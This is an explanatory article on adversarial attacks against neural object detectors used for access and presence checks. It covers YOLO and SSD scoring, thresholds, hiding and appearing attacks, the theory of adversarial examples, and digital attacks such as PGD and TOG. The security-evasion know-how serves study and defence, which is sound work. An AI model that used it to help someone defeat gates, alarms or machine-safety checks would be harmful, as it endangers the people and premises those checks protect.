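# Adversarial attacks on object detectors that guard access decisions

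## From camera image to access decision

An object detector is a neural network that takes a digital image and reports which objects appear in it, usually with a box around each one. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled example images. Detectors are used to count vehicles, track the ball in a football match and find pedestrians in front of cars. Some are also used for presence checks, which are automatic decisions that depend on whether a detector reports a given person or object in view. For example, a gate opens when a face is in view, a machine runs only while its operator stands in place, or an alarm sounds when somebody walks into a yard at night.

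An adversarial attack on a presence check is a deliberate change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the detector give a wrong answer. The change is called a perturbation, and a perturbation that covers one clearly visible area, such as a printed sheet placed in the scene, is called a patch. Hiding attacks make the detector miss an object that is there, and appearing attacks make it report an object that is not there. The next section covers the theory of why small changes can have this effect. The attacker's task depends on how the detector gets from pixels to a decision.

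### Candidate boxes and their scores

Early neural detectors worked in two stages: the first proposed regions of the image that might contain something, and the second classified each region. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes for the whole image in a single pass, mostly to gain speed. The one-stage detector in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) processed 59 images per second on hardware of the time, compared with 7 for the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and was slightly more accurate. The other well-known one-stage family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who develop the current versions, describe it in *Ultralytics YOLO26* as the real-time detector that industry deploys most widely.

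The first YOLO is the easiest to follow. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell is responsible for objects whose centre falls inside it. The network predicts two candidate boxes per cell, which makes 98 per image. Each candidate consists of two numbers for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. For each cell, the network also predicts the probability of each object class, given that the cell contains an object.

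Redmon and colleagues defined confidence as a product:

confidence = Pr(object) × IoU

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes coincide. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). The formula uses the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. The true box is known during training, but afterwards the network has to estimate the product of the object probability and the IoU from the image. Multiplying that product by the probability of the class "person" gives the confidence score for a person in that box. If the object probability is 0.95, the IoU is 0.8 and the probability of "person" is 0.9, the score is 0.68, although the probability that the box holds a person is 0.86. A confidence score is therefore not simply the probability that a person is there, and because other detectors compute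 it differently, the same score from two models may not mean the same thing.

SSD starts from boxes of preset shapes and sizes spread over the image. For each box, the network outputs one score per class and four corrections that shift and resize it to fit the object. The version for 300-by-300-pixel images has 8,732 candidate boxes. Current models have a similar number. Ultralytics, the company that maintains the newer YOLO versions, reports 8,400 candidates for YOLO26 on an image 640 pixels across.

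These totals do not depend on what is in the image. An empty yard and a crowded one both yield 8,400 candidates, and in the empty yard nearly all the scores should be close to zero. The detector finds people by assigning these scores, with no earlier step that locates a person, and most of the attacks in the later sections work by changing the scores.

### The threshold and the removal of duplicates

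Two steps reduce thousands of candidates to a short list of detections. The first discards every candidate whose score is below a fixed threshold. The second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, because several candidates usually land on the same object. As *Efficient Single-Shot Multibox Detector for Construction Site Monitoring* (2018) describes it for SSD, this step keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it with an IoU of more than 0.5, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

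An invented example shows both steps. A camera watches a gate where one person is waiting, with a dim upright shape further back. Three candidates for "person" stand out from the rest:

| Candidate | Left, top, right, bottom edge (pixels) | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 100, 300, 400 | 0.90 |
| B | 220, 100, 320, 400 | 0.75 |
| C | 450, 150, 530, 390 | 0.30 |

A threshold of 0.5 removes C. A and B are both 100 pixels wide and 300 high, and B sits 20 pixels to the right of A. They share an area of 80 × 300 = 24,000 square pixels and together cover 36,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Because this exceeds 0.5, suppression deletes B. Only box A remains, and the presence check registers a person at the gate.

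Dropping C was right if the dim shape is a coat on a hook, because the threshold prevented a false report. If the shape is a second person waiting to slip through behind the first, the threshold caused a miss. A threshold of 0.25 would keep C and reverse both outcomes. No threshold is correct in both cases, because the later steps rely only on the score, which is 0.30 either way.

The example also shows that a hiding attack has to bring every candidate on the person below the threshold, while an appearing attack needs to raise only one candidate, anywhere in the image, above it. Lowering A from 0.90 to 0.40 does not hide the person at the gate, because B is still at 0.75 and no stronger box remains to suppress it. Neighbouring candidates draw on largely the same pixels and weights, however, and their scores tend to move together, so hiding is not necessarily harder in proportion to the number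 of boxes.

Suppression can also cause misses. When two people stand so close together that their boxes overlap beyond the limit, the procedure treats the second person as a duplicate of the first. This hardly matters for a check that only detects whether anybody is present, but it does for a gate that is supposed to admit one person at a time.

Researchers set thresholds for different purposes, so published values need to be interpreted with care. Liu and colleagues discard candidates with confidence below 0.01, apply suppression at an overlap of 0.45 and keep the 200 best detections per image. The low confidence threshold suits a benchmark based on how well a detector ranks its detections, but a gate that used it would open for almost anything. In their example pictures, they show only detections above 0.6, which is closer to what a working system needs.

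Some newer detectors can do without suppression. YOLO26 has two output branches. One gives several candidate boxes per object, and the other is trained to give just one, which leaves only the threshold to apply. Ultralytics still makes the branch with suppression the default because it is slightly more accurate, scoring 40.9 against 40.1 for the smallest model on a scale explained at the end of this section. Several export formats for small devices cannot run the single-box branch and use the other one instead. The survey *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, revised September 2026) reports that the two smaller models of the preliminary YOLO27 keep suppression as an option, while the larger ones drop it. Suppression is likely to remain common for some time on the cheap hardware that many presence checks run on.

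### Detectors that answer only "person" or "no person"

A microcontroller, the single-chip computer inside a light switch or a door sensor, typically has a few hundred kilobytes of memory, which is too little for most detectors that draw boxes. But a system that only checks whether somebody is there doesn't need boxes. The smallest models take the whole image and output two scores, one for "person" and one for "no person". There are no candidates to sort or duplicates to remove, and the threshold applies to a single number.

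The standard test for such models is Visual Wake Words, named after the wake words of voice assistants, where a tiny always-on model waits for a cue and then wakes a larger system. Google researchers built the dataset in 2019 by relabelling about 115,000 images from COCO, a public collection of everyday photos. According to *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025), an image counts as "person" if somebody fills at least 0.5% of its area. MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark suite for very low-power hardware, uses 96-by-96-pixel images for this task. At that size, 0.5% of the image is about 46 pixels, perhaps four wide and eleven high.

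The suite's reference model is a MobileNet, a network designed for phones and smaller devices. It takes up 325 KB after quantisation (storing its numbers at low precision, usually as 8-bit integers). With no attacker present, it classifies about 86% of the test images correctly.

*RNNPool* (2020) reports that "person" images make up 47% of the training set, so a device that always answered "no person" would be right about 53% of the time on a similar mix. The reference model is far more accurate than that, and its accuracy is not unusual for its class. *Pex* (2022) lists a range of microcontroller models for the same task, with accuracies from 83.5% to 89.1%. MLCommons, the consortium behind the suite, still sets a quality target of only 80% on its *Benchmark Suite Results* page.

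Some of the errors come from wrong labels in the dataset. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024), in *Wake Vision*, estimate that 7.8% of the labels in Visual Wake Words are wrong, so a model is sometimes marked wrong for a correct answer. They built a larger successor and had people relabel its test images, which reduced the label error rate there to 2.2%. Their best training procedure still reached only 85.72% accuracy. The two results are not strictly comparable because the images differ, but the very small size of the models seems more likely than bad labels to be the main reason for an error rate of one in seven.

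Overall accuracy doesn't show how a model's errors divide between missed people and false reports, which matters most for security. Take 1,000 test images, half of them with a person. A model with 86% accuracy makes 140 mistakes. One such model might miss 120 people and raise 20 false reports, while another might miss 20 people and raise 120 false reports. Both would get the same benchmark score, but an intruder would be more likely to get past the first undetected.

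Accuracy on a mixed collection of photographs is also a poor predictor of accuracy at a particular doorway. The camera there has one angle, one background and its own lighting, and its errors will tend to repeat. If the model misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next, which looks almost identical. Banbury and colleagues therefore test separately for distance, lighting, and apparent age and gender, as well as for pictures of people, such as drawings and statues, which their dataset labels "no person" by default. Mistaking a poster for a visitor is an ordinary error for a tiny detector, and it can happen even when nobody designed the poster to cause it.

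People build controls on models of this size. Pimpalkar and Niture (2024), in *Towards Contactless Elevators with TinyML using CNN-based Person Detection and Keyword Spotting*, made a prototype lift panel that listens for a spoken floor number only after its camera has detected somebody waiting. It runs a quantised MobileNet of under 250 KB on 96 by 96 pixel greyscale images and detects people with 83.34% accuracy. A mistake there delays a passenger by a few seconds. Banbury and colleagues list other uses with more at stake, including poacher detection and the "wake" arrangement, in which the tiny model switches on a larger and more capable one. That arrangement saves power, but if the tiny model misses an intruder, the larger model never receives the image, so its better accuracy cannot correct the mistake.

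### Two kinds of presence check

The lift panel and a burglar alarm both check whether a person is present, and both act when they detect one. If the detector misses someone, the lift panel denies that person access, whereas the alarm lets an intruder go unnoticed.

A presence-required check grants access, or lets a machine run, only if the detector reports something, such as an operator at the controls or a face at a gate. An absence-required check does so only if the detector reports nothing. For example, a robot may move if no one is detected in its work area, or a visitor may pass if a camera finds no forbidden object.

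| Kind of check | Detector misses what is there | Detector reports what is not there |
|---|---|---|
| Presence-required (operator at a machine, face at a gate) | Inconvenience: the machine stops, or the gate stays shut for a legitimate user | **Security failure:** the machine runs unattended, or the gate opens for nobody |
| Absence-required (intruder, forbidden object) | **Security failure:** the intruder or the object gets through | Inconvenience: a false alarm |

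Appearing attacks thus threaten presence-required checks, and hiding attacks threaten absence-required ones, so the two kinds of check should use different confidence thresholds. An engineer who wants to be strict sets a high threshold for detecting an operator at a machine, which causes more unnecessary stops, and a low threshold for detecting an intruder, which causes more false alarms. A factory setting of, say, 0.5 isn't tuned for either check.

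Some systems combine both kinds. The gate in the worked example may be meant to open only when one person is in view with no second person behind them. Then both errors are security failures, and moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

"Inconvenience" can also be too mild a word. A guard who has answered thirty false alarms in a week may switch the alarm off, and an attacker can provoke false alarms for that purpose. A gate that will not open is usually just a nuisance, but it is dangerous in a fire. The table shows which error defeats the purpose of the check, but operators still have to consider what harm the other error could do at their site.

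A presence-required check is also limited because it establishes only that a face is present, not whose face it is, and no improvement in the detector can change this. A stranger can pass the check by standing in front of the camera, without any attack. Where identity matters, a separate system has to establish it, and the presence check is at most a first step.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

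Studies of attacks differ in what they allow the attacker to do, and a success rate means little without that information. The most important detail is the attacker's goal, which includes whether the detector should miss an object or report a false one, and which check the attack targets. An attack that makes a detector label a dog as a cat may count as a success in a laboratory, but it will not open a gate that opens only when a person is detected.

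Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can calculate how any change to the image would alter the scores. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be the exact confidence scores or just the final decision. Anyone can observe the decision at a gate by watching whether it opens. An attacker who can't see any outputs has to prepare a perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target, an effect known as transfer.

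In practice, the distinction between the two is less firm than the terms suggest. Jocher and colleagues publish the code and trained weights of YOLO26, and Visual Wake Words, the dataset on which Pimpalkar and Niture trained the model for their lift panel, is also public. If a manufacturer makes only small changes to published weights, the attacker can study a very similar model. How much this helps the attacker depends on how well attacks transfer between the two models, which has to be tested, but relying on the model's secrecy as a defence would be unwise.

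The last element is the point of access, and there are three:

- **The scene.** The attacker can change only what the camera sees, for instance with a printed patch or a piece of clothing. The change has to go on working as distance, angle and light vary, and the attacker controls none of these fully. This is the weakest form of access and the easiest to get, because it requires no contact with the equipment.
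- **The camera link.** The attacker alters the image data between the camera and the detector, and can set each pixel exactly. Experiments on digital images assume access of this kind, usually with a limit on how much each pixel may change. That limit is written ε.
- **The model.** The attacker alters the stored weights, the threshold or the data from which the network learned. A detector whose threshold somebody has changed from 0.5 to 0.99 will miss most people without any perturbation at all.

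The second of these is a reason for some scepticism about the research. Somebody who controls the camera link could replay a recording of an empty yard, which would defeat even the best detector and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Such an attacker would have reason to make subtle pixel changes only if something else, such as a guard watching a screen, would notice the replay. Experiments on digital images are still useful because they show how sensitive a network is under the best conditions for the attacker. But they are much weaker evidence for predicting break-ins than tests in which a camera films a real scene.

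### Average precision and attack success rate

Average precision (AP), one of two measures that recur in the experiments, is the usual summary of how well a detector works, and many researchers report an attack by how far AP falls. It combines precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. If candidate C in the example is a second person, a threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. If C is a coat, a threshold of 0.25 gives a precision of one half and a recall of 1. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve, here on a scale from 0 to 100. For detectors with many classes, researchers average AP over the classes and often call the result mAP. The figures of 40.9 and 40.1 for the smallest YOLO26 are mAP values measured on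 COCO; the largest model reaches 57.5.

AP is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a rather indirect measure of how well a presence check works. It covers all confidence thresholds, while a gate operates at one. It also depends on how tightly the boxes fit. On COCO, Liu and colleagues report that the same output from the smaller version of SSD has an AP of 41.2 if a box counts as correct from an IoU of 0.5, and 23.4 if it has to reach 0.75. A presence check still works if the box cuts off the intruder's feet, so an attack that only makes the boxes fit less tightly can lower AP sharply without letting anybody through. Averaging over many objects can also hide a weakness. For the same detector, AP is 39.6 on large objects and 5.3 on small ones, which suggests that a person far from the camera is hard to detect even without an attack.

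The attack success rate is more relevant here. It is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal, but each study defines "trial" and "goal" for itself. Suppose a detector finds the person in 86 of 100 images. With the attack in place, it finds the person in only 43 of those 86 and still misses the other 14. The success rate is 57% if all 100 images count as trials, but 50% if only the 86 images in which the detector originally found the person count. The first rate includes the 14 misses that also occurred without the attack. The tiny models make frequent errors even on unaltered images, so an attack success rate for them is close to meaningless without the corresponding figure for those images.

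A trial may be a single photograph, one frame of a video or a whole walk past the camera. Suppose a patch hides its wearer in 90 of the 100 frames recorded during one walk. The attack succeeds in 90% of frames, but it fails for the walk as a whole if the alarm sounds on any single detection.

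## Theory: why small changes can move a detector's score

A detector that handles grainy images well can still fail on an image that looks perfect if someone has added a perturbation calculated to fool it. Early explanations blamed the complexity of neural networks, which was thought to make their outputs change unpredictably from one image to the next. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks behave too much like a weighted sum, whose result is easy to shift when it has many inputs. Most later theories either build on this linear argument or dispute it.

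### Many small changes in the same direction

The simplest presence detector is a linear model. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs x are the image's brightness values, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). If the weights are w, the total is w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to x, the total changes by w·η.

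Suppose that no input may change by more than ε. To lower the total, the attacker darkens every input with a positive weight by ε and brightens every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the total the same way, and no other permitted perturbation pushes it further:

largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The perturbation's visibility depends mainly on ε, but the shift also grows with n, so a small ε can produce a large shift when the image has many inputs.

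A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 inputs. Experiments often limit the change to each input to ε = 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Suppose, for illustration, that every weight has a size of 0.001. Changing one input can then shift the total by only about 0.00003, but changing all of them together can shift it by 0.87.

The model converts its total z into a score with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 0.49 gives a score of 0.62, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the check registers a person. Subtracting 0.87 leaves −0.38, which gives a score of 0.41, so the check no longer registers a person.

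Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift in the total grows only with the square root of n. In the example, this shift is about 0.005, which changes the score by roughly a thousandth. The calculated perturbation changes each input by the same amount as the noise but moves the total 166 times as far. Noise could match it only if ε were five times the full range from black to white.

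The coordination of pixel changes therefore matters far more than their size, so a manufacturer learns very little about a detector's resistance to attack by testing it on grainy images. Training on random noise doesn't help much either. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that calculated perturbations fooled an ordinary network in 89.4% of cases, and networks trained with two kinds of random noise in 86.2% and 90.4%.

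The same sum applies to patches, which change few inputs but can change each one a lot. A patch that alters each of its inputs by half the brightness range needs to cover only about 1,700 of the 27,648 inputs to shift the total by 0.87. Those inputs make up a square of 24 by 24 pixels, or 6% of the image. The real figure depends on where the large weights lie, which no general formula can predict.

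### Gradients and the two standard attacks

Real detectors have dozens of layers and are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Close to any given image, a linear model approximates the network. The weights of that model are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input.

Attack methods usually take the gradient of the loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is a number that rises as the answer of a model with weights θ to the image x gets further from the correct answer y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step that raises it:

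η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear model this is exactly the best perturbation from the example above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

If an input has moved more than ε from its original value, the correction Π brings it back within that limit. Both methods need white-box access to the target model or a substitute model.

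In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed PGD as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For each of several test images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the permitted range, and the final losses hardly differed. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to miss a much worse perturbation nearby, although only a mathematical proof could rule one out. A failed PGD attack is also weak evidence of safety if the network's gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking.

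The difference in strength between FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes many, is evidence against a purely linear account. If a network were linear within ε, one step would do as much damage as many. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network against attack and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 56.1% of the images correctly under FGSM but only 45.8% under PGD. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite the general advantage of iterated attacks as a reason to think that the network's curvature also matters.

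Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised the best-known objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They called the formal argument unconvincing and described classes of images on which linear models do not have the weakness. The argument does have a gap, because the ordinary total w·x is also a sum over n inputs and may grow with n too. If the total in the example had been 20 instead of 0.49, a shift of 0.87 would have made no difference.

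In their account, the vulnerability arises when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. A boundary can separate the training images correctly and still be tilted so that it passes very near them. A strong penalty on large weights during training removes most of the tilt, and the model then comes close to simply assigning each image to the class whose average image is nearest. Linearity thus makes the attack possible, but how far the score moves relative to the threshold depends on the weights that training produces. This raises the question of why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

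### Features that predict well but break easily

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, such weights are often correct. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not people can see it. They call such a pattern a feature and define it as a function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if on average it agrees with the label:

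E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. It improves accuracy on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

Their main experiment tests whether such features carry real information. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, for example a dog to "cat", then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs still looked clear, but their labels were plainly wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

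The new network got 63.3% of them right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the wrong label from the true one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. The network still got 43.7% right. Since the visible content could only mislead it, it must have learned from the perturbations, so these contained patterns that really do go with cats.

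The account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns works on both. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that a perturbation aimed at one of twelve digit classifiers still produced an error rate of 87.9% when all twelve voted together. There is therefore reason to expect that a perturbation made for one manufacturer's presence check will also work on others trained on the same public dataset.

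Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that some adversarial images exploit nothing in the data. He built perturbations that fooled one network, did not transfer to others trained the same way, and taught a new network nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in a footnote. They replied that fragile but useful features are enough to keep networks vulnerable, even if there are other causes.

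It was unclear how common each kind is until Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting points and checked whether the perturbation also changed the copies' answers. If those answers barely changed, they attributed the image to a bug in that one network. On CIFAR-10, about 64% of the successful adversarial images at ε = 1/255 moved the copies' answers by less than a tenth of the normal difference between two classes, compared with 0.2% at ε = 8/255. So at 8/255, the size most experiments permit, the features account explains nearly all successful adversarial images, at least for this network and assuming that copies trained alike learn the same features.

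They also applied slight rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial images. Of the images made by ordinary PGD, 95% kept their false label, but 86% of those built not to transfer to other networks went back to the correct one. An attacker who can change only the scene can't control the exact angle and light, so attacks that exploit bugs in a single network are probably of little use to them.

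Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training gave a robust network once they had filtered the fragile features out of the training images, but this claim has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network classified 42.2% of images correctly at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. A network trained directly on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training, classified 61.6% correctly at 8/255. New fragile features had appeared despite the filtering, which suggests that cleaning a dataset will not by itself make a detector safe.

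Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a newer explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Networks often represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, activating one concept partly activates others. An attacker can combine many small, irrelevant activations into a large false one.

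In toy networks that had to represent 6 to 90 classes in a third as many dimensions, the perturbations found by PGD pointed almost exactly where the superposition theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and a mid-sized image classifier that also point to superposition as one cause. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. A tiny detector might be more vulnerable to this kind of interference because it has few dimensions, but it also has far fewer classes to distinguish, so the theory gives no clear prediction for it.

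### The capacity that robust networks need

If ordinary training produces fragile features, an obvious remedy is to change the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the worst perturbation of each image, and in the outer one, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low despite these perturbations. The network has to correctly classify every image in a box around each training image. A boundary that avoids all the boxes is usually more complicated than one that only separates the training images, so the network needs enough capacity, or size, to represent it.

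"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how a network's size affects training against attacks by repeatedly doubling the size of a digit classifier. The smallest version had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It learned to read digits with normal training, but when trained against PGD attacks it gave the same answer for every image. For a presence check, the equivalent would be a detector that always reports "no person", which would be useless even though attackers couldn't change its output.

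That network had fewer than 15,000 weights by a rough count. A 325 KB person detector with 8-bit weights can hold about 300,000, but telling people from backgrounds is also much harder than reading digits. The collapse therefore suggests that small detectors are at risk but doesn't prove it. Adversarial training did less harm to a large network, but the widest CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on unaltered images still fell from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3%. Detectors that start at about 86% have little accuracy to spare.

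Other researchers disputed that size helps at all. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening a small network step by step made it no safer against a stronger attack based on optimisation. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) calls surplus capacity a liability, partly because the published models of Mądry and colleagues left much of their capacity unused. These objections are strongest against the idea that a larger network is safer under any kind of training, a benefit Mądry and colleagues had found only against one-step attacks. The objections are weaker against the claim that adversarial training needs extra capacity.

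Later work on larger models mostly supports that narrower claim. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with 6 million to 316 million weights and derived formulas for the best use of a given computing budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews this and related studies and reports that greater width, depth and more training data all improve robustness in vision, but that scale alone does not solve the problem. The smallest classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained had nearly twenty times as many weights as a typical microcontroller detector, so extending their formulas down to that size would be guesswork.

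*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size. This average covers random changes, geometric masks and image corruptions. Noise and calculated perturbations behave differently, so the trend is a better guide to the effects of bad weather than to those of a deliberate attack.

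### One perturbation, thousands of candidates

The theories above concern classifiers, which give one answer per image. The smallest presence detectors are classifiers, so the theories apply to them directly, and hiding and appearing attacks differ only in whether they lower or raise the score. Detectors that draw boxes are different because a single perturbation acts on thousands of scores at once. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, note that an attack can target the class scores, the positions of the boxes or even the step that removes duplicate boxes. They follow a common division of attacks into vanishing (hiding), fabrication (appearing) and mislabelling. Mislabelling can also defeat a check for people, since a person reported as a dog is not listed as a person.

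Because a detector scores many candidate boxes, a hiding attack has to lower the score of every candidate on the person, whereas an appearing attack has to raise only one. Non-maximum suppression does not undo an appearing attack, because it always keeps the highest-scoring box.

The linear argument also shows why lowering every candidate's score is harder than lowering one. Suppose that two candidates on the same person both score 0.62 and each has weights of size 0.001 on all 27,648 inputs. Changing an input can lower both totals if its two weights have the same sign. If the signs differ, any change that lowers one total raises the other equally, so the attacker gains nothing for the pair. If the signs agree on 95% of the inputs, both totals can fall by 0.82, which lowers both scores to 0.42. If they agree on only half, as unrelated weights would, both totals can fall by at most 0.43. That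 lowers the scores only to 0.51, and the detector still reports the person. With ten unrelated candidates, the limit is about 0.21, which leaves the scores at 0.57. Real detectors are probably closer to the 95% case, because the scores of neighbouring candidates tend to move together.

At the gate from the previous section, two candidates on the waiting person scored 0.90 and 0.75, and a dim shape behind scored 0.30. Suppose the attacker can shift the total behind any one score by 0.87. A hiding attack lowers the person's scores to 0.79 and 0.56, which are still above the 0.50 threshold, so the detector still finds the person. An appearing attack of the same size raises the dim shape's score to just over 0.50, so the detector reports a second "person".

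Appearing attacks are not always easier. The dim shape was already close to the threshold, but a candidate on a bare wall might score 0.01. Raising that score to 0.5 takes a logit shift of 4.6, while lowering a person's score from 0.90 to 0.5 takes 2.2. An attacker who wants a false report needs only one success but often has to shift the score further. Which attack is easier depends on the detector, the scene, the threshold and whether the check combines several frames.

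A network can report an object in an image that looks nothing like it. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen class, but the results still looked like noise. By one measure, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. The region that the network classifies as "cat" therefore spans almost all the dimensions of image space, and Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why every image has an adversarial one close by.

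Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, as this idea predicts. This is a correlation, though, and adversarial training could have caused both the smaller regions and the robustness. Even the most robust networks used about 250 dimensions. Detectors are also trained on a lot of background, so noise should fool them less easily than it fools a classifier that must always choose one of ten classes, but the results do not show how much less.

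Salvatore and colleagues review the competing theories and conclude that researchers have not yet agreed on why adversarial examples exist. For anyone relying on a presence check, the larger gap is that none of the theories predicts how often attacks succeed in practice, which only experiments can show. Success depends on the particular detector's weights, which affect how far its scores can shift, and on how far those scores are from the threshold. A bound on the shift also doesn't establish whether an attacker without the weights will find the right direction, or whether a printed pattern will preserve that direction when filmed from three metres away in poor light.

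## Experiments on digital images

In these experiments, researchers change the pixel values in an image file and pass it directly to the detector, without printing or photographing it. They usually know the model's weights, so they can use its gradients to compute the perturbation, as in FGSM and PGD. Most report mAP before and after the attack, using photographs from COCO or PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 object classes.

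### Misleading every region at once

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended early attacks on classifiers to detectors by treating each region of interest as a classification problem. The attack was on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The method assigns a wrong label to each region that contains an object, then searches for a single perturbation that makes the detector output all the wrong labels. Each step adds up the gradients of the regions that the detector still classifies correctly, and the search stops when none are left.

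Xie and colleagues met a difficulty that does not arise with classifiers. The perturbation also affects the detector's first stage, so the detector may propose new regions and classify those correctly. They therefore targeted about 3,000 overlapping regions per image instead of 300, so that almost any new region lay close to one that the perturbation already caused the detector to misclassify.

The attack was tested on four versions of Faster R-CNN using 4,952 VOC photographs. It reduced mAP from between 58.7 and 72.1 to between 2.0 and 5.9. The perturbation had no size limit, but was typically smaller than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. With its rows and columns shuffled, the same perturbation lowered mAP by less than half a point from the score without an attack. The damage therefore came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size, as the linear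 argument predicts.

### Making objects vanish, appear or change label

An attacker at a gate needs the detector to make a particular kind of error, and in *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a separate attack for each kind. TOG adjusts the image until the detector's output matches an answer the attacker has chosen. The detector's weights, which training adjusts to produce correct answers, stay fixed.

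The vanishing attack aims for an empty list of detections, so the perturbation lowers the scores of all candidates. The fabrication attack pushes the output as far as possible from the original detections, which fills it with false objects. The mislabelling attack aims to keep the original boxes but change their class names, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella".

No input could change by more than 0.031 of the brightness range, or about 8/255. The table gives mAP on VOC. The backbone is the part of a detector that turns pixels into features. The mislabelling column is for attacks that try to make the detector assign the class it had considered least likely.

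| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | Same perturbation on every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD, 300-pixel images | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 31.8 |
| SSD, 512-pixel images | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 46.2 |

The second row matters most for small devices, because many of their detectors also use a MobileNet. The lighter backbone gave no protection against an attacker who knew the weights.

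For the last column, Chow and colleagues calculated one vanishing perturbation in advance and added it to every test image. It did less damage than a perturbation made for each image, but it worked on scenes that the attacker had never seen. They call this a black-box attack, although they calculated the perturbation on the same detector they attacked, which requires full knowledge of the model.

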